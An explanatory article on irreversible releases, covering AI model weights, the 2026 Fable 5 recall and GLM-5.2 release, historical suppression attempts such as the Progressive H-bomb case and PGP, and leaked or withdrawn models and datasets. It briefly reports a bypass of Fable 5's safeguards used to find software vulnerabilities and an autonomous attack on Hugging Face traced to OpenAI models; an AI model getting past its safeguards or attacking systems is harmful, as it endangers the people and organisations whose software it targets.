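# Irreversible release: AI model weights and dangerous knowledge that cannot be recalled

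## What makes a release irreversible

A release is irreversible when the releaser cannot take back what was released. In artificial intelligence, the standard example is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Research methods and leaked secrets are similar because they are easy to copy and the copies do not depend on the original. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how much irreversibility should count when they decide what to publish, especially when the same release would also do a great deal of good.

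A developer that controls a model's weights can withdraw the model after launch, as the American company Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it launched two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either version, including its own foreign employees. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow bypass did not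 justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

But the recall did happen, and the controls stayed in force for 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

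Meanwhile the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* both date the release to 13 June, the day after the shutdown. But *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 13 June Z.ai offered the model only to subscribers of its coding service. Z.ai posted the weights on 16 June under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, pass on and sell copies. Z.ai could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 as completely as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 during those three days, but not after it posted the weights.

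The weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. By 17 June Willison could choose among nine providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*, in the chip maker's catalogue, lists a version for use anywhere in the world. An order to Z.ai would have stopped only Z.ai, not the other providers or anyone who had saved a copy of the weights.

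### What a recall would take

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers and is used through an app or a programming interface. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models that come with all their training data and code. Control drops sharply once the weights are posted. A provider can shut down a hosted model in an afternoon, even if it lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), but a developer cannot withdraw weights it has posted, even if it has kept the training data and code private.

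Bengio and colleagues write that once the weights are public, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of these models as a shared international problem for the same reason. These arguments rest on how digital files work rather than on a count of failed recalls. A complete recall would require finding every copy, including those on offline disks, and getting every holder in every country to delete the file and any altered versions, which may no longer match the original. It would also require stopping anyone from uploading the model again, since one surviving copy is enough to restore it.

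That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The real odds would probably be worse, because the people who want a model for harmful purposes are the least likely to delete it.

Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can partly recall a model by taking it down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix the copies people already have. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas a provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once.

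Even a hosted model can never be recalled quite completely. Anthropic's customers kept whatever Fable 5 wrote for them between 9 and 12 June. A developer can also recall a model only as long as its weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

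Many users value a release because it is permanent. In a 13 June announcement, preserved in aloknnikhil's forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, Z.ai's founder contrasted GLM-5.2 with intelligence "subject to revocation at any moment". The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown of Fable 5 revealed a government "kill switch" and pushed customers towards Chinese models. A hospital or ministry that builds on downloaded weights knows that no foreign official can turn them off, because the weights cannot be recalled.

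### Acts, access and harm

"Irreversible" can describe an act that nobody can undo, access that nobody can withdraw, or harm that nobody can repair. Writers on AI releases often shift between these meanings, even though one can apply without the others.

If a developer deletes the only copy of an old model's weights, the act is irreversible because the weights cannot be recovered. But no outsider has gained lasting access to anything, and quite possibly nobody is worse off.

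A developer might make a small translation model public by mistake and set the page back to private an hour later. That reverses the act of publishing, but anyone who downloaded the model in the meantime keeps it for good. This does no harm, and much permanent access is similarly harmless. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, few of which anyone would want to recall. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety.

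Irreparable harm needs neither of these. Had someone used Fable 5 in its first three days to cripple a hospital's computers, and had a patient died, Anthropic could still have ended the launch and cut off all access. The patient would still be dead. (Nothing of the sort came to light. In its statement of 12 June Anthropic said that it had received no report of a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result.)

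Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible, meaning that access to the weights cannot be withdrawn. Whether the harm is also irreversible depends on what people do with the model and how quickly others can respond. A case for restraint has to establish both, and evidence that access is irreversible does not show that the harm is.

People often call decisions of this kind "one-way doors", a term from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Bezos distinguished "Type 1" decisions, which are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", from "Type 2" decisions, which a company can take back. Type 1 decisions call for slow and careful deliberation, while individuals or small groups with good judgment should make Type 2 decisions fast. His main complaint was that large companies put reversible decisions through the heavy procedure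 and become slow and timid. A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos advised deciding with about 70% of the information one would like to have, and added that mistakes may do little harm if one is good at correcting course. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can do very little to correct a mistake.

In a footnote to the letter for 2015, Bezos called the opposite mistake, treating one-way doors as two-way doors, less interesting because companies that make it habitually "go extinct before they get large". That reassurance applies poorly to AI. A retailer that makes a reckless bet bears the loss and goes out of business, but a developer that releases dangerous weights may lose hardly anything, because most of the damage falls on strangers.

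### Methods and secrets

Published knowledge is in one respect harder to withdraw than model weights, because readers can remember a method and restate it in words that a search for the original text would not find. Philosophers use the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Even the news that something is possible may create such a risk.

Open weights also make published attack methods more durable, because how dangerous a method remains depends partly on whether anyone can still change the model it targets. Anthropic's new classifier made the Amazon researchers' technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards mostly useless, but a technique that strips the safeguards out of GLM-5.2 will keep working on every copy that exists today.

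Knowledge can also spread while the weights remain private. When Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers gained similar capabilities. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same code with older open-weight models. The institute concludes that a developer can restrict access to a model but not to a capability. The episode doesn't fully support that conclusion, because finding flaws is easier in code where another model has already found some than in unexamined software. But at the least, the announcement gave others a good idea of where to look, which was part of the advantage.

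The owner of a leaked secret never decides to release it, so the decision that matters is the earlier one about how much to spend on guarding it. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves have no reputation, customers or legal standing to protect, so stolen weights would also reach people under fewer constraints than an ordinary developer.

### The argument for restraint

Permanence alone does not show that anyone should hold back. The argument that they should joins it to six further claims:

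1. **What a developer or researcher releases stays available.** Neither the releaser nor a government can recall it, whatever their legal powers.
2. **Having it confers the ability to use it.** A person who holds the weights or the written method can put them to work without rare skills or equipment.
3. **The releaser cannot control later use.** Licence terms and built-in refusals do not hold back someone determined to get round them.
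4. **The release adds to what is already available.** Specialists call this addition the marginal risk. Anthropic denied that there was any in the case of the Amazon report, since its tests showed weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, finding the same vulnerabilities.
5. **Defences may prove inadequate.** This is the premise on which resilience strategies, plans to limit harm by strengthening society's defences while the capability spreads, stake the most.
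6. **Waiting brings useful information.** A few more months of testing, or of experience with a hosted version, would show more clearly what the model can do and who would misuse it.
7. **Others will not soon release the same thing anyway.** If they will, one developer's restraint buys only the time until they do.

The conclusion is that a release should meet a higher standard than a reversible step would. It is not that nobody should release anything.

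An invented example shows how much higher the standard for an irreversible release might be. Suppose a model will either turn out well, with a benefit of 1, or turn out badly, with a total loss of 10 if it stays available for good. If nobody can withdraw it, the release has a positive expected value only when the chance of the bad outcome is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the provider can switch the model off after 1% of the loss has occurred, the loss is only 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 91%. The gap between these thresholds narrows if the harm comes quickly, because a provider that notices only after most of the damage has happened can prevent little of it by switching the model off. Irreversibility also matters less if the release itself adds little harm. Someone who expects a rival to publish an equally capable model next month can agree that the release is permanent but think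 this is only a weak reason to hold back.

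## Attempts to suppress secrets and software after publication

Governments and companies tried to suppress published information long before anyone could download an AI model. Four famous American attempts concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb (1979), the encryption program PGP (released in 1991), a number that unlocked films on disc (2007) and the files for a 3D-printed pistol (2013 onwards). None of them made the material unavailable. This fits the first premise of the argument for restraint, that a release stays available whatever the releaser or a government does. The four cases are weaker evidence for a general rule, because people mostly remember suppression when it fails.

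### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 the left-wing American monthly *The Progressive* commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no access to classified weapons documents. Over six months he visited weapons plants, interviewed government employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine asked the US Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that much of the text was secret by law and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

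On 26 March the federal judge Robert Warren banned publication of the technical passages. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. The magazine's side argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually anyway, to which Warren answered that "time itself may be very important". He rested the ban largely on what he called the "disparity of risk", meaning that a thermonuclear war would be irreversible, whereas a later court could correct a wrongful ban.

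While the ban was in force, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that government witnesses had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed extracts on 11 June. The department obtained a court order against the newspaper, but two days later it printed the whole letter.

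Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had meanwhile worked out a cruder design without seeing Morland's. He described it in a letter to another senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The department got an order to stop *The Daily Californian* from printing this letter too, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September. The government then dropped its cases as moot, since a ruling could no longer make any difference. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal on 1 October, and The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

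This case is an awkward test of the premise, because the government acted before the magazine had published anything. The magazine obeyed the injunction, but the government still failed because it could not control other people who knew or could work out much the same thing. The injunction, which Warren issued on the deadline for the May issue, delayed the article by six months. It is hard to know whether the delay slowed any country's weapons programme.

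### An encryption program and a disc key

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program for encrypting email. American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. A friend posted the program to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) admitted that he had believed this label controlled where the posting went, when it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world improved the program, and by September 1992 there was a second version in about ten foreign languages.

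US Customs agents contacted Zimmermann only after that, in February 1993, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, and prosecutors subpoenaed his email records. For the next three years he could communicate with his former collaborators abroad only through lawyers. The government dropped the case in early 1996, as Stanford CIS's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002) recounts, by which time PGP was becoming the world's most widely used email encryption software. A conviction would have punished Zimmermann but would not have removed the copies of PGP already on computers abroad.

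Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, reports that Robert Morris, a retired official of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, told him the agency had been particularly worried about the program's source code because it would show many people how to write strong encryption themselves. In 1995 Zimmermann published that code as a printed book, which Wikiwand's *Phil Zimmermann* describes as a way around the limits on exporting digital code. The export restrictions collapsed in 2000, and strong encryption is now part of every web browser.

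Most people would now count the failure to suppress PGP as a good outcome. Zimmermann, who created PGP and is not a neutral source, writes that it helped 8,000 civilians escape from danger during the Kosovo conflict. If officials had managed to recall it in 1993, human rights workers would have lost it along with criminals and foreign governments.

The third case involved something much smaller, a single number. Film studios protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with an encryption scheme called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). On 11 February 2007, a member of the hobbyist forum Doom9 posted one of its keys, a 16-byte number that was not tied to any one film or player. With the right software, people could use it to copy discs. In April, the body that licensed AACS began sending legal demands to remove the key. On 1 May it sent one to Digg, a news site where users voted stories up the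 page. Digg deleted posts and closed accounts, but its users flooded the site with the number, and the founder promised to stop deleting the posts.

By the next morning a Google search for the key returned nearly 300,000 results, and by that Friday the BBC found almost 700,000. People printed the number on T-shirts, sang it and had it tattooed on themselves. A programmer put it into the Linux operating system, where it stayed until 2024.

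The licensing body could also change the key on newly made discs, which was a better response than the letters because the leaked number would then unlock only older discs. But in mid-May, a week before discs with the new key reached the shops, someone reported having extracted that key from a preview copy of the *Matrix* films. The companies could keep changing the key for future discs, at some cost and with mixed success, but could do nothing about the discs they had already sold.

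### Files for a printable gun

In early May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed, led by law student Cody Wilson, posted the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within two days. The US State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether arms export rules covered them. Wilson agreed to remove them from the group's own servers, but Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying that the demand to remove all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard."

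Macpherson reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (2013) that the handgun blueprints were on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay by 10 May, a day after their withdrawal. Fortune (2018) found that they stayed in circulation for the next five years.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 for the right to post its files again, arguing, according to Lawfare, that the State Department had violated its constitutional rights to free speech and to bear arms. A federal appeals court refused to let it post while the case went on. Judge Davis (2016), who wrote the opinion, used nearly the same argument as Warren in 1979. Davis wrote that if the court let the group post and later changed its mind, the files would "remain online essentially forever" (quoted by the law blog 600 Camp). He also wrote that a ban might harm the group's rights temporarily, while posting might harm national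 security permanently (quoted in Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*). A dissenting judge objected strongly to the consequences for free speech.

The permanence argument works well for the group's new files, which nobody had posted yet. But the Liberator files had been on foreign websites for three years by 2016, so the court could not prevent whatever permanent harm they could do.

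In 2018 the federal government changed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the group publish the files. A judge in Seattle blocked the release at the last moment, and gun rights activists promptly put the files on another website.

### Why the copies survived

The four cases differ a good deal, but some of the same things kept defeating the people who wanted the material gone.

The AACS key was easy to copy because it is only 16 bytes long, short enough to print on a T-shirt or memorise. The weights of the Chinese AI model GLM-5.2 take up about 94 billion times as much space, and downloading them over a 100-megabit connection takes about 34 hours. Their size doesn't stop anyone who wants the model, but it does make most people depend on a few large hosts to get it, which was never true of the key.

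The copies were also in many countries. *US State Dept. orders removal of 3D-printed gun designs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2013) noted that even before the takedown, Defense Distributed was serving the Liberator files from Mega, a storage company in New Zealand. The ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, reported that foreign postings had put the matter beyond US authorities' control. American officials could pressure Wilson, who lived in Texas, and Zimmermann, but they had much less power over the people abroad who had copies.

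Some people who held copies wanted to share them because they had been told not to. A representative of The Pirate Bay boasted in 2013 that the site had not taken down a single file under outside pressure in nearly ten years. Wilson's website, DEFCAD, also began in defiance. In December 2012 the printer maker MakerBot removed gun parts from its public library of designs. In response, Wilson helped to set up DEFCAD to host them, and the site published the Liberator five months after the removal.

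Others can also rediscover a suppressed secret independently. Hansen reached a rough version of Morland's design by himself, and hobbyists who had extracted one AACS key went on to extract its replacement. But rediscovery isn't automatic. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it before he saw a draft of Morland's article. (Rathjens was the first to pass the draft to the Department of Energy.) No one will independently arrive at the exact weights of an AI model such as GLM-5.2, but another developer can train a model that does the same things.

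Trying to suppress something can also draw attention to it. The blogger Mike Masnick named this the Streisand effect in 2005. In 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand had sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her house in an online archive of 12,000 photographs of the Californian coast. Before the suit, people had downloaded the picture six times, including two downloads by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site over the following month.

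Attention did more damage in the *Progressive* case because it revealed information about the design. Before the trial, a reader of Morland's article could not have known whether an amateur had got the design right. The Argonne scientists complained that the government had confirmed it by going to court, and that nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources whether it was right. A government that tries to suppress a dangerous method risks confirming to unsure outsiders that the method works.

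Researchers who looked beyond dramatic examples reported in 2025 that the circulation of banned books in the United States rose by 12% on average relative to comparable books. The bans backfired, but far less than in the Streisand case. The result is an imperfect guide to takedowns because a book banned by one school or library stays on sale elsewhere. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. Researchers at MIT found that shares rose from about 5,500 every 15 minutes to about 10,000 shortly after the block, though some of that rise might have happened anyway because the story was new and spreading.

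Both results measure attention, not use. Most of the people who posted the AACS key in May 2007 wanted to annoy the film industry, and many probably never copied a disc. A takedown that publicizes a dangerous file may add little harm if the publicity reaches only people who would never use the file, but it adds more if it reaches the few who would.

### The attempts nobody hears about

Most well-known attempts to suppress published secrets and software failed, partly because hardly anyone learns that there was something to suppress when suppression works. Judging all attempts by the well-known ones is therefore a form of survivorship bias.

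Known cases can greatly overstate how often suppression fails, because failures get more publicity than successes. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts at suppression, 900 succeed and 100 fail, and that the public hears about half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. It will then know of 50 failures and nine successes. The failure rate among known cases would be about 85%, when the true rate is 10%. These numbers are made up, and the actual failure rate could be much higher than 10%, but a list of famous cases cannot show whether it is.

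English courts have issued "super-injunctions", which forbid the press to report a story and also to report that a court has forbidden it. In September 2009 the oil trader Trafigura obtained one to stop *The Guardian* from reporting on an internal inquiry into toxic waste dumped in Ivory Coast. It collapsed within weeks, after a member of parliament mentioned it in a parliamentary question and Twitter users worked out the remaining details. The public can discuss this super-injunction only because it failed, since any that still hold remain secret.

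In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that keeps a blacklist of web pages with sexual images of children, listed a Wikipedia article because of the album cover it showed. The publicity spread the picture to other sites, and the foundation admitted that "on this occasion our efforts have had the opposite effect". The rest of the blacklist attracted no such publicity. That does not prove that the other entries worked, but it does make this well-known entry atypical and a poor basis for judging the whole blacklist.

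Some attempts at suppression are known to have succeeded. In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who later gave evidence for the government against *The Progressive*. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the article, and recalled and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the government also got some of the changes it wanted to *The Codebreakers*, David Kahn's history of secret writing.

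Both of these successes came before the material reached the public. *Scientific American* knew how many copies existed and was reluctantly willing to destroy them. The record of failures exaggerates how hopeless suppression is in general, but these successes do not contradict the premise, which concerns what happens after release.

A fair test would select cases by whether someone attempted removal, regardless of the outcome. Researchers could take every removal demand that one agency or company sent in a given year, count the copies an ordinary search found before and after, and compare them with similar material that nobody tried to remove. The book study comes closest to this design, but it measured borrowing rather than the survival of copies. Until someone runs such a test on dangerous files, the best support for the premise that published material cannot be recalled is still the practical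 argument about what a complete recall would take, which the famous cases illustrate but do little to prove.

### Eradication and friction

People disagree about whether takedowns work partly because they confuse two aims, eradication and friction. Eradication means that no one who might use or share the material still has it. Friction means that getting it takes more time, skill, money or legal risk than before. The famous cases are strong evidence that eradication is unlikely once copies are out, but weaker evidence that takedowns fail to add friction, because a file can be on The Pirate Bay and still be too hard to get for most of the people who would have clicked on a link.

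New Jersey's actions against Defense Distributed have mostly made the group's gun files harder to get. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue unless the group stopped publishing the files for residents of the state. The group took them off its website and for some months mailed them to buyers on USB drives and memory cards instead, as Krause recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who lacked a gun maker's licence. The group went back online in 2020, but it now turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

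After seven years of legal trouble, the best-known publisher of these files had gone from letting anyone in the world download them to checking who requested them. Krause's court upheld the dismissal of the group's suit in February 2026 because the group had not shown that its code expressed anything. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

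It is hard to say how many people the screening has stopped, because court records cover the group's actions but not what its rejected visitors did next. Some had an alternative in Deterrence Dispensed, a loose online collective that designers formed in 2019, with no single owner for a state to sue. By 2020 it claimed thousands of members, many in places where making an unlicensed gun is illegal. Pressure on a publisher that obeys the law may therefore send the keenest users, whom a government has most reason to worry about, to publishers that don't.

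The benefit of making a file harder to find depends on the kind of harm it could cause. Suppose that 10,000 people would try to misuse a file, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and that removing it from ordinary websites deters 90% of them. The expected number of successes falls from ten to one. If each success is a shooting, removal prevents nine shootings on average, even though anyone who looks hard enough can still find the file. But if a single success would be a catastrophe, removal helps much less, because the chance of at least one success falls only from near certainty to about 63%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the 1,000 who persist are likely to be more capable than the 9,000 who gave up.

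The first premise therefore needs a small correction, because a takedown may still keep released material from many people, even though it stays available to those willing to look for it. The correction hardly matters for weapons that only a government could build, because a government will look. It matters more for harms that many careless or impulsive people might cause.

Governments can also create friction by regulating the hardware that a file needs. The Associated Press' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (June 2026) described a New York law, the first of its kind, that could force makers of 3D printers to build in technology that blocks gun printing. Because printers have to be manufactured and sold, the state can regulate them more easily than a file on a foreign server, although printers that people already own are harder to reach. Governments could try something similar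 with the chips that run large AI models, for as long as dangerous models need more computing power than most people have.

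## Withdrawn AI models, code and datasets that stayed in circulation

AI developers have tried several times to withdraw weights, code or data that others had already copied. These cases test the first premise of the argument for restraint more directly than a magazine article or a printable pistol can. In most cases, anyone who looked could still get a copy.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. Meta published the code and details of the training, but researchers and officials had to apply for the weights (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Meta also limited the licence to non-commercial research to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

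The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers instead of from a central server. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon carried the model and that somebody had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its way of sharing models with researchers.

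Meta then tried to remove copies from ordinary websites. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor asked GitHub to cut off access to a repository called llama-dl, saying that it hosted the model or helped people to download it. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its forks (copies in other users' accounts), 403 repositories in total. The head of Hugging Face also warned users not to upload the weights there. But neither GitHub nor Hugging Face could stop the torrents, which did not run through their servers.

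On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download. By 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. The LLaMA leak tested recall only briefly, because Meta soon had little reason to keep trying to remove the old weights from circulation. It is better evidence about the risk of giving weights to selected outsiders, since one leaked copy was enough to defeat the approval process.

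### Two models withdrawn by their makers

Microsoft deliberately released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it within hours, deleting it from GitHub and Hugging Face. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had made the model by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for harmful or offensive output. Slashdot, quoting the news site The Information, reported that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication.

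404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, had put it online just before Microsoft withdrew it, and was still offering it when the company wrote about the withdrawal that week. In July 2026, 27 months later, the Hugging Face page for one of the re-uploads, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads over the previous month. Featherless, a commercial service, was also still listing the model in 2026 on its *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) page.

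The re-upload carries an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, so Microsoft would probably have struggled to force the copies offline even if it had tried. The case shows that deleting one's own copy does not recall a model, but it is weaker evidence of what a determined legal campaign could achieve. It also isn't evidence of harm, since the team had skipped a test rather than failed one.

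The reason for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was more serious. The New York company Runway created the image generator, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an index of online images used to train the model, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The observatory also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it immediately. Eight months later it published a version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it, and David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for these "tainted models" to be withdrawn as well.

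Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there. The company described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining. The model had been the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). But it was still available on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

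Copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face too. A forum user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train the model further but got an error page at the old address. The first reply gave the address of another repository with the same content. A different mirror, which has Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* as its front page, was still up in August 2026, two years after the removal.

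### Retracted datasets

Withdrawn models that make the news are a biased sample. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, reduced this bias by listing 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, then selecting the two most cited of those their creators had retracted. These were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC, video of people on the campus of Duke University. Both disappeared from their official websites in 2019, after an investigation criticised how the creators had collected the images and how others were using them. The study also included Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older dataset that was still available, for comparison.

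People often work with a derivative of a dataset (a cropped, cleaned or relabelled version, or a model trained on the images), so searching only for the original datasets' names would have missed much of their later use. Peng and colleagues therefore first listed each dataset's derivatives. They then used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited the original or a derivative, and read a sample to see which had used the data. The analysis covered 946 papers and 41 derivatives.

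In 2020, the year after the retractions, papers in the sample used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample included about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals were probably closer to 270 and 365. Even these estimates would be too low, because the researchers kept finding derivatives missing from their list.

MS-Celeb-1M was still available in full from the Internet Archive and from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) had also noted that people were still downloading it there. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so its retraction may have nearly eradicated the original files. But two derived datasets containing its images were still online, and most of the continued use was of derivatives. One of them, a set of cropped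 images for recognising the same person in different cameras, had always been much more popular than the original.

Licences did little to limit this use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, yet 18 of the 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it offered those models under licences that allowed commercial use.

A later count suggests that use fades over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. Part of the drop may come from the method, since the later count relied on Google searches for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that named only a derivative. The paper also described the dataset as no longer publicly available, although earlier researchers had found it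 on Academic Torrents. The two counts are too small and were made too differently to give a rate of decline, but an ageing dataset with no official home would probably lose some users.

Peng and colleagues chose widely cited datasets, and popular datasets are the most likely to stay available after retraction. A retracted dataset that only a dozen people downloaded might well be gone.

### The Claude Code leak

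The largest recent takedown effort by an AI developer was for software rather than model weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. An outsider quickly noticed, and within hours copies had spread across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

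Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub at first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 repositories. According to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic then withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 forks. A developer that wants to remove copies quickly has to rely on broad requests, which can cover far more repositories than it is prepared to defend.

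Deleting the leaked code also could not undo what competitors had learned from the leak. The code contained dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not yet released, including an assistant that keeps working while its user is away. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025, after which Anthropic removed the software and took down the public code. Neither leak included the weights of the Claude models.

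No leading developer has publicly confirmed a theft or leak of its closed model weights in 2025 or 2026, but attackers have broken into companies that handle AI models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that OpenAI later traced to its own models. The attack shows that such companies are vulnerable, but it was not a theft of frontier weights. The lack of confirmed cases does not prove that no weights have been stolen, because a thief who wants to use a model has good reason to keep quiet. For now, the evidence that leaked weights stay available comes from older and much weaker models such as LLaMA.

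### How copies persist

The simplest surviving copy is a mirror, an identical upload in another account or on another site, but the host can delete it. A torrent has no such host. New users need only a short link to join, and the torrent keeps working as long as the people sharing it have every piece of the file between them. Obscure files are easier to lose than popular ones because fewer people share them.

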